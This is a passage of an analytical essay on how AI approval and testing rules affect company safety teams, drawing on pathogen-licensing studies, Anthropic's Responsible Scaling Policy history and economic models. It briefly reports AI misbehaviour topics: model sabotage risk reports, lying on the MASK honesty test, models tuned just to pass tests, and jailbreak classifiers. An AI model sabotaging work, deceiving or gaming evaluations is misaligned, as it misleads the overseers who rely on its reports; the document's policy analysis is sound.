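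Some kinds of evidence need more expert judgement than others. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, note that tests of whether a model would help an amateur engineer a pathogen still rely heavily on human specialists. Lawyers and administrators can file reports and follow changes in the law. The worst case is work that needs experts and finds no dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of counting the computing power used to train a model, which determines whether many laws apply. Engineers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data, and regulators might audit those decisions, without making anyone safer.

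The EU's exemption for companies that cannot find qualified outside evaluators suggests that regulators expect a shortage of experts. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies building frontier systems and say that technical expertise is scarce in government. A government that hires its own testers will recruit from the same small group of experts, which would take longer than one release cycle to grow.

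The premise about hiring is nearly always true over a few weeks but much less certain over a few years. A new red teamer needs time to learn the company's models and tools, so existing staff have to meet a demand that arrives a month before release. Over a longer period, managers decide where the extra effort comes from. The economist Gan models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's model, when a regulator asks for more safety work, the company takes the computing power from capability research or from customers. The displacement argument assumes that the company takes it from other safety work instead, but nothing forces a company to do that.

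Companies have reasons to take resources for required tests from other testing. Anthropic's 2026 financial filing, which Gan quotes, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded supply. Hiring more testers helps little if they cannot get time on the chips. Berger and colleagues found that compliance did more damage to research at pathogen laboratories when institutions paid for it out of research budgets, and the people they interviewed recommended separate funding. A rule that lists tests but does not specify resources for them leaves managers free to take the time from open-ended red teaming.

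The premise about value is the hardest to test, because without the rule the team might have searched for new hazards, or the model might have shipped earlier. The evidence can also be worth more to outsiders than to the company. A red team's private findings do not help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think providing that help is the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now.

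A rule displaces little other work if the company already runs the required tests. For example, American laboratories that had strict security before the pathogen rules tightened in 2012 paid little or nothing extra. A rule displaces the most work when it requires something that a team considers useless and would not otherwise have done. The team is sometimes right, but the reviewer may have noticed a danger that the company preferred to ignore.

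So the argument is strong against a long list of prescribed tests that companies receive shortly before a release, but much weaker as a prediction about companies that know the requirements years ahead and have the money to expand their teams.

### A measured case: licensing dangerous pathogens

Researchers have compared research output before and after the US began licensing work on dangerous pathogens, but no such comparison exists yet for AI regulation. In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post, which no law prohibited. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Congress responded with laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register and secure listed pathogens, and the government to vet laboratory staff. These laws license people and places, whereas an AI approval regime would judge a product. But the burden fell on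 the scientists who study how to detect and treat the same diseases, much as the burden of AI approval would fall on safety teams.

Dias and colleagues studied the effects in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, leaving out those the laws would not have affected, such as reviews. They then divided the counts by the research funding recorded in two databases. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. The paper counts are from Morse.

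| Organism | Under the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole change. If costs unrelated to the rules rose by the same factor for all three organisms, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

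Interviews suggest that the rules were part of the cause. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that all the researchers she spoke to complained about paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long and that research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. The rules required researchers to record precise volumes even when moving a drop of material between containers in the same laboratory. In a separate survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades.

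Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, doubts that the figures isolate the effect of the rules. He co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of them, so he was not neutral, but his objections are reasonable. The study did not account for the kind of research being funded. Testing a treatment on monkeys in a high-security laboratory costs far more than studying bacteria in a dish, and the price of laboratory animals had risen. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, though this should have affected research on the comparison bacterium too.

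Funding for anthrax and Ebola research also grew after 2001. A sudden increase would probably have reduced papers per dollar even without new rules, because new laboratories buy equipment and train people before they publish. The comparison with *Klebsiella* corrects for this only if funding for *Klebsiella* research grew similarly. Counting papers also doesn't measure their benefit, since a vaccine trial may count as one paper but protect more people than a dozen others.

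The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose after 2002, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, although many soon left. So licensing seems to have made protective research more expensive, while extra public money more than covered the increase. An AI company's safety team would need a similar budget increase to do as much research as before.

Many university, public health, veterinary and company laboratories dropped out of the select agent programme after the rules tightened in 2005 and 2012, and Berger and colleagues name the cost of security as a major reason. A laboratory that gives up its pathogens also loses the staff who know how to handle them. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that, before the main rules took effect, the government expected them to apply to more than 1,500 institutions, at a first-year cost of between $23,400 and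 $730,400 each. Just over 400 facilities were registered at the end of 2012, though the forecast may simply have been too high.

The benefits of the rules are as hard to measure as the lost work. Laboratories reported no thefts of listed pathogens between 2004 and 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. Still, 93.4 percent of the researchers in one survey agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

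### Whether AI can do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier think AI will make much of this work cheap. They disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, do some red teaming, write and file reports, and answer regulators' questions. They expect human red teaming for new kinds of risk to remain expensive, and no software can shorten a waiting period fixed by law. If they are right, automation would handle the routine work and leave experts to search for unknown hazards, which is what critics of approval want.

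O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law about models that could help amateurs to engineer pathogens. It would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary found that a tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent. The figures are placeholders. They acknowledge that dangerous models could arrive before the tool does. Checking the tool's error rates would also require a set of models whose dangers experts had already established by other means, which is slow work.

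O'Keefe and Frazier's prediction that costs will fall assumes that the amount of regulation stays the same, which it may not. A reviewer who knows that a company can generate a report in an afternoon has less reason to keep the request short. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves imagine government AI systems drafting many versions of a rule while company systems comment on each one. Someone who understands the model still has to check any document that carries a legal penalty, and checking a long generated report can take more time than writing a short one. Automation is therefore more likely to save experts time if the rule limits what a reviewer can ask for.

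Marino and Lane argue that manual compliance will become impossible as AI systems grow larger and change more often. They propose an "Inspector" program that checks an AI system against the law and a "Mechanic" program that alters the system wherever it fails, with the cycle repeating until the system passes. This could work well for a requirement such as removing errors from a dataset. For a poorly understood danger, it could become automated proxy compliance, because the Mechanic would keep adjusting the model until the test stopped detecting a problem that might still be there.

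Automated testing also needs a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 did. As agents take over more of the testing, a shortage of chips may limit safety teams more than a shortage of people does.

### Small developers and size thresholds

Many compliance costs are fixed, which makes them heavier for small companies. Suppose a risk framework and its reports take 2,000 hours to write, about one person's working year, whatever the size of the company. That is 1 percent of a hundred-person safety team's yearly capacity and 20 percent of a five-person team's. The small company is also less able to hire a specialist, so its researchers are more likely to do the work themselves.

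Legislators have responded with size thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53 for its heaviest duties, though some duties in both laws apply to frontier developers of any size. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a small frontier developer in New York still has to publish transparency reports. A company that only builds products on someone else's model does not count as a frontier developer.

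Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is another common threshold. It roughly indicates a developer's wealth, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million in 2023. The number of models covered depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies by their annual spending on AI research or computing, which would spare small developers and avoid disputes about what counts as training.

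Thresholds do nothing to reduce the cost for a company just above the line, which gives companies near it a reason to stay below. They also exempt small developers whose models may be dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

Many small drug companies handle the pathogen rules by hiring contract laboratories, which spread the cost of security and vetting over all their clients. Small AI developers could use third-party evaluators in the same way, but those evaluators already struggle to keep up with the largest companies' releases.

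## What safety teams experienced under company release rules

No safety team in the United States or Europe has needed a regulator's approval for a frontier model, but several have worked under their own companies' release rules. The best-documented rules are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

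Anthropic's policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the company tested its models against them. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to put a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place before release. Like approval regulation, the policy required tests and could block a release, but Anthropic reviewed its own models and could rewrite the rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that from the second version on, a footnote also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

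In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a personal account of how the old policy had affected work inside the company. Most of what outsiders know about its effect on daily work comes from him. He had developed the idea with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on it. He is married to the company's president and had pushed for the change for about a year, so he had reasons to stress the old version's flaws while defending the general idea.

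### Work the policy brought about

Karnofsky's best example in the policy's favour is resistance to jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to trigger ASL-3, the third safety level. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the main model. Karnofsky thinks they prioritised this work largely because of the policy, and that Anthropic's models would otherwise be easier to jailbreak on these topics. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with stronger safeguards.

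Once the classifiers were invented, engineers had to build them into the company's products without making those products slow or expensive. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get partners who sell the models to run the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. The official in charge of the policy also took part in their decisions. Karnofsky expects that without the goal, some teams would have cared and others would not, leaving the protection weak. By contrast, a former OpenAI employee said in 2025 that safety information there was so siloed that staff could not tell what the company had promised.

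Even so, Karnofsky is unsure that the result justified the effort. The strongest filters cover a narrow set of dangers, and the same work might have made the models somewhat safer against many more. The argument that required work displaces better work depends on this comparison, which Karnofsky could not settle even though he watched the work from inside the company.

### Security measures and deadlines

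ASL-3 also required better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, mainly limits on how fast data could leave its network, which would slow down anyone copying the large weight files. Karnofsky thinks it was good that the policy made the company build up its security staff and skills faster. But he worries that Anthropic neglected ordinary improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He is also unsure that protecting weights deserved priority over other security work.

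Staff disagreed about whether the standard had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from its scope, where the text had previously explicitly excluded only those working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Under a law requiring approval before deployment, a developer would need the reviewer's agreement to narrow the standard so close to a release. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available. If so, the reviewer would have had to choose between delaying the release and granting an exception.

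The first version of the policy also set a deadline for repeating tests. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said the extra days had improved elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. A model tested without them can look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that the omissions posed little risk and did not blame the deadline for them, though a hurried team could easily make the same mistake.

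### Pressure to find no danger

Anthropic never fully defined the levels above ASL-3, but staff understood those levels would require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

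Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky also felt pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he was close to those decisions and outsiders cannot check most of them.

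Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much judgement was involved. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that the model had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It supplemented this judgement with a published report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

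Better tests might not have settled such questions. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A reviewer with a veto would face the same uncertainty, and every request for stronger evidence could take a safety team months without producing a clear answer.

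Karnofsky also warns of two dangers in rules that ask too much for too little benefit. Staff who care about safety do much of the work such rules create, which can take them away from their most important tasks. People who think a required measure is unreasonable may also try to meet its wording while ignoring its purpose (proxy compliance). He gives no figures for the hours lost and no example of a team that met only the letter of a rule, so this is weaker evidence than his account of the classifiers.

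Some of these problems would be smaller under a law. Anthropic feared that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead, but a law that applied to every developer would remove much of that fear. Testers would still know that a bad result could delay a release, though an outside reviewer could check their conclusions. Karnofsky says that if governments wanted rules strict enough to keep risks low, he would suggest a system inspired by the FDA, in which developers have to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also recommends having third parties judge such arguments and sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Karnofsky's account is therefore better evidence against fixed thresholds that a company cannot realistically meet than against approval in general.

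### Reports without a penalty

The old policy also led to a safeguards report that Karnofsky worked on and found useful. Anthropic wrote it when it activated ASL-3, to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. The report took time to write, but by collecting information from across the company, the team learned where its protections were weakest and which parts of its argument mattered most. Later, when someone proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update, which discouraged changes that would have added risk.

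Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and clearly beneficial. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than the world record. The jailbreak target was difficult but possible to meet, but the security requirements at the highest levels were out of reach, partly because he and the policy's other designers had worked out what would make the risk low without asking what a company could do.

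Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer implies that Anthropic will pause on its own if it cannot keep risks acceptable. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it can change, and grades its own progress. One goal is to develop an internal red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic reported that it had done so by 2 April, five weeks later. That goal was easy to meet because it only required launching projects, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals.

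The other main addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic describes the dangers, test results and safeguards, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Because the schedule is not tied to individual releases, a safety team can do much of the writing outside the busy weeks before a launch. The company must still publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks in certain areas than earlier ones.

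Under the old policy, a report that found the safeguards inadequate would have implied a pause, so its writers were under pressure to argue that the safeguards were adequate. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier and says he would not have been excited to work on such reports under the old rules. He is probably right about that pressure, but a company describing the dangers of its own models still has customers, investors and regulators to think about.

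Anthropic has added some outside checks. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board, can request an external review. A review is mandatory only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. METR has published a review of part of one report. An approval regime could not simply copy the new arrangement, because a veto is meant to make release depend on test results.

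### Objections to dropping the pause

Many critics saw version 3.0 as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He preferred openly ending the experiment to pretending that it worked. But he thought Anthropic's own history showed that even softly binding commitments had been very good for safety, because the company had treated breaking them as a serious matter. In a second post, he wrote that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

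One critic told Karnofsky that he had been assured by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. Williams and Freund write that the commitment had always been conditional because it included a way out, but that Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct that impression.

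Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report and then justifying the release will not alarm the public the way a pause would. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which would protect safety work more directly than a list of required tests.

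On balance, Williams and Freund came to support the change. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the commitment and then invoked the exception to it, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer openness to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new reports and roadmap. But they say the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors respond.

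### Testing under competitive pressure

OpenAI also had a voluntary safety framework in 2025, but no law specified how long or how thoroughly it had to test. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces a Financial Times article from April that year, which cited eight people familiar with the process and reported that the company had cut testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers of o3, a new reasoning model, were getting less than a week, so they could easily have missed dangerous capabilities that take months to find.

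OpenAI had also promised to test versions of its models trained further on specialised data, such as virology, to see how much help a determined attacker could get from them. According to the report, OpenAI did this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model, and never published equivalent results for newer models such as o1 and o3-mini. The tests needed outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power. Managers can evidently cut back expensive safety work even when no regulator is taking up their staff's time.

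OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its tests, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said there was no agreed way to make the specially trained versions and that its methods were the best it could manage. Former staff also objected that the company tested near-final versions of models instead of the released versions. OpenAI said the two were "basically identical".

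Automation could explain part of the change, since days of automated testing may cover more than weeks of work by hand. It does not explain why outside testers were also short of time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said it had relatively little time with o3 and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and six months with GPT-4 may have been unusually generous. METR later had three weeks with GPT-5, so testing time has not fallen steadily. But Axios reported in July 2026 that outside researchers often had to share one connection to a new model, so they quickly reached its usage limits and could not finish large evaluations before the release.

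There is less testimony from inside Google and xAI, so outsiders have to judge them largely by their releases. Gallagher describes cases found by the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety policies. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The score alone is not enough to tell whether that model was really more honest or had only been made to pass the test.

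In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think system that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Google's policy called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said its tests of the earlier model still applied, then said it had run additional ones. OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI called its policy's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

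Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the company's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the main policy focused on the most important risks and handle other legal duties elsewhere. The split may spare its safety team from writing every internal plan with lawyers in mind, but it also means the state can enforce only the weaker document.

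## When required tests displace the search for hazards, and when they add to it

Under Anthropic's release rules, staff built stronger jailbreak filters but also felt pressure to conclude that models were not dangerous. Nobody can know what they would have done without the rules. Using mathematical models of similar situations, some economists find that outside requirements draw effort away from the search for danger, while others find that a reviewer with a veto gets companies to test more than they would choose to. The results differ because of a few assumptions, mainly about what the reviewer can see.

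### Rewards for measurable work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay a worker when only some of the worker's tasks are easy to measure. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and drill the basic skills on the exam instead. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students answers to the state's tests to improve her own rating.

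In the main version of the model, the worker's burden depends only on total effort across all tasks, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome. The worker will do a certain amount without extra pay and doesn't mind how it is divided among the tasks. The employer offers a fixed wage and can add a bonus that rises with measured results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. Without a bonus, the builder divides the hours as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more by moving hours from care to speed, and does so until no care is left. The best contract therefore has no bonus. The economists think this helps explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing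 on time. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

Under an approval regime, the developer is in the builder's position, and permission to release the model is the bonus. A reviewer can count how many listed evaluations a company has completed, but cannot easily tell a thorough open-ended search from a careless one. The listed tests can be very narrow. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) mentions that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

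Unlike the builder's care, open-ended search would probably not fall to zero. That result assumes a worker who has no preference between the tasks, and many safety researchers took the job because they want to find dangers. Also, unlike a bonus, a pass mark gives no reward for more work on the listed tests once a model has passed, so a team can go back to searching unless those tests have used up all its time.

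Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, in which the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂). *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If work on one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger, because it encourages work on both.

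Required tests can both add to a safety team's search for hazards and displace it. Software that runs a model through thousands of tasks for the reviewer can also help staff look for new problems, but a week spent formatting the results doesn't help them find any. A reviewer who requires little paperwork should therefore displace less of the search than one who requires the same tests in a special format.

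The economists also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company could have one group work through the reviewer's list and another search freely for hazards. This would protect the search only if managers did not move searchers to the list as the deadline approached.

### A hundred weeks and six hazards

How much a list displaces depends on how a developer would have behaved without it. Every number in the following example is invented. A model has six hazards, of which three are on the reviewer's list and three are not. A team that spends *c* staff-weeks on listed tests finds, on average, a share 1 − exp(−*c*/20) of the listed hazards. If it spends *d* staff-weeks on open search, it finds a share 1 − exp(−*d*/60) of the unlisted ones. The expected number of hazards found is therefore:

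3[1 − exp(−*c*/20)] + 3[1 − exp(−*d*/60)]

Listed tests and open search both have diminishing returns. The first 20 weeks of listed tests find 63 percent of the listed hazards, and the next 20 weeks find 63 percent of those that remain. Open search takes 60 weeks to find the same share, because nobody knows where to look.

Suppose a careful developer has 100 staff-weeks and spends 40 on listed tests and 60 on open search. A careless developer spends 20 staff-weeks on listed tests and none on open search. Then a rule requires both to spend 80 staff-weeks on listed tests.

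| Developer | Listed weeks | Open weeks | Listed hazards found | Unlisted hazards found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, without the rule | 40 | 60 | 2.59 | 1.90 | 4.49 |
| Careful, with the rule and the same staff | 80 | 20 | 2.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 |
| Careful, with the rule and 40 extra weeks of staff | 80 | 60 | 2.95 | 1.90 | 4.84 |
| Careless, without the rule | 20 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
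| Careless, with the rule | 80 | 0 | 2.95 | 0 | 2.95 |

(Some totals differ by 0.01 from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

The same rule makes the careful team worse at finding hazards. The team had already found most of the listed hazards, so moving 40 weeks from open search to listed tests turns up only 0.35 of a hazard on average, when open search would have turned up 1.05. The careless developer had no open search to give up, so the rule helps it find more hazards.

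Hiring can reverse the loss. If the careful team grows to 140 staff-weeks, it keeps its open search and finds more than it did before the rule. About 23 of the 40 extra weeks are enough to break even. Until the new staff arrive, though, the rule leaves the team worse off.

The length of the list matters as much as whether there is one. If the rule required only 40 weeks of listed tests, the careful team would lose nothing, because it already does that much, and the careless developer would still improve from 1.90 to 2.59. The second 40 weeks cause the harm and add little for anyone.

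The effect of required tests across the whole industry depends on what share of developers are careful. Under the 80-week rule with no hiring, each careful developer finds 0.69 fewer hazards and each careless one finds 1.05 more. The rule therefore reduces the total number of hazards found if more than about 60 percent of developers are careful. Outsiders may find that share hard to judge, and careless companies have an incentive to describe themselves as careful.

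The example also assumes that open search is fairly productive. Nobody has measured how productive it is, but it would have to find hazards about five times more slowly before the rule stopped hurting the careful team. The example counts all hazards equally, although an unlisted one may do more damage because nobody has prepared for it. It also counts the hazards a team finds, and finding a hazard protects people only if someone then fixes it.

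### A reason not to look

A rule can discourage open search even in a well-staffed company if finding a hazard leads to trouble that the company could have avoided by not looking. Polinsky and Shavell studied this problem for ordinary products. In their model, a company doesn't know how much harm its product will do but can pay to find out. They compare a rule that lets the company keep what it learns private with one that requires it to tell customers.

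A company that is allowed to keep quiet publishes good news and hides bad news. Customers only partly distrust its silence, because the company may not have looked for problems. When the law requires disclosure, bad news reduces the company's sales, so knowing the truth is worth less to the company and fewer companies pay to learn it. In the simple case where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the company's gain from looking under mandatory disclosure is exactly half of society's gain. If the effect were strong enough, the law would defeat its own purpose because companies would have almost nothing to disclose.

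In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be the better rule. Mandatory disclosure helps customers make better choices because they learn everything a company knows. But the companies in the model cannot improve a product after learning that it is dangerous, as an AI company often can. If a rule discourages a safety team from looking for hazards, the public loses both the information and the fixes it could have led to.

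Under an approval regime, finding a hazard can also delay the release. Leaving that delay aside, suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra month of open search costs a company $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious hazard. If the hazard goes unnoticed, it has a 30 percent chance of causing an incident that costs the company $200 million, an expected loss of $60 million. Fixing it costs $10 million, so finding it early is worth $50 million. A 10 percent chance of finding it is worth $5 million, which is more than the search costs, so the company should search.

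Now suppose the company must report the hazard to a reviewer, and the report delays the release at a cost of $40 million. Finding the hazard is then worth only $10 million, and a 10 percent chance of that is worth $1 million, half of what the search costs. The company does better not to look. In general it searches only if

*K* < *p*(*A* − *F* − *D*)

where *K* is the cost of the search, *p* the chance of finding a hazard, *A* the expected loss avoided, *F* the cost of the repair and *D* the cost of the delay. With these figures, the company stops searching once the delay costs more than $30 million.

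The company's decision not to search may be bad for everyone else. If the incident would do $1 billion of damage in total, most of it to other people, the same search is worth $25 million to society after subtracting the full cost of the delay. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would restore its reason to search. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, a duty to disclose no longer discourages companies from looking for risks. In their model, customers expect full compensation, so they stop caring about the risk and bad news doesn't reduce sales. But a reviewer's delay would still cost the company money, and some AI accidents could do more damage than any company could pay for.

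A reviewer can address hazards it can name in advance more directly, by requiring tests for them. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, a duty to disclose findings would not discourage them from investigating. A required test gives the government that control over the hazard it covers, because a company that must run the test cannot avoid learning the result. Companies still have a reason not to look for hazards that the required tests don't cover. A court can punish a company for hiding a finding, since it can order staff to testify, but it can hardly punish a company for not doing a search that nobody thought to require.

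The calculation depends on what a finding leads to. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic over how to interpret results it already had, and he gave no example of staff avoiding a search. The formula also leaves out some of managers' reasons to search, such as their own values and the fear that an outsider will find the hazard first.

### How a veto can increase testing

In Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval, a regulator's veto makes companies test more. The company gains from releasing any product, while the regulator wants only products above a certain quality. Before applying, the company can run up to two experiments, and everyone can see whether each succeeds. The company also has some private knowledge of its product's quality.

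Suppose quality means the share of trials in which the product works, and the regulator's bar is 32 percent. (These numbers are invented but fit the model's conditions.) A promising product that has worked in 3 of 10 earlier trials (30 percent) needs one successful experiment to pass, which brings it to 4 of 11 (36 percent). A weaker product that has worked in 2 of 10 needs two successes, which bring it to 4 of 12 (33 percent). The company would release either product immediately if there were no regulator, but the veto means it must first pay for at least one experiment.

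When a company applies after one success, the regulator can't tell whether its product is the promising one or the weaker one. It can approve only some of these applications, which deters many companies with weak products from applying. As a result, the average quality of the products it approves is often exactly what the bar requires. In this model, a veto gets companies to produce the evidence the reviewer demands but gives them no reason to produce more.

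The model also predicts that false approvals after a short period of testing are more common for large companies. Large companies can run another experiment cheaply, so those with weak products are more willing to keep testing instead of applying early. The regulator can therefore trust early applications from large companies more often, but it sometimes approves a weak product as a result. Frontier developers are large and test for only a few weeks before a release, so a reviewer of AI models might face the same problem.

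*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that can test a product for as long as it likes, paying for each day of testing while evidence arrives gradually. The paper varies how much power the reviewer has. Suppose a reviewer thinks that approving a bad product does nine times as much harm as approving a good one does good, and so would approve once the product is at least 90 percent likely to be good. If the company can apply only once and the reviewer must answer yes or no, the company tests until that likelihood reaches 90 percent and then stops.

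A reviewer who can send the company back for more evidence will demand more than 90 percent, because the company pays for the tests. Companies then test promising products for longer. But they give up sooner on doubtful ones, which they expect would cost too much to get approved, so the reviewer gets less evidence about those. Developers would rarely give up on a frontier model, because it is worth so much to them, so the increase in testing probably matters more for AI.

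Henry and Ottaviani also compare a reviewer who sets the approval standard before the research starts with one who decides along the way. The reviewer who commits in advance chooses a lower standard, because that persuades companies to keep testing products they would otherwise abandon. Both the reviewer and the company are better off. This result counts against the habit of asking for one more test and secret standards such as the White House framework.

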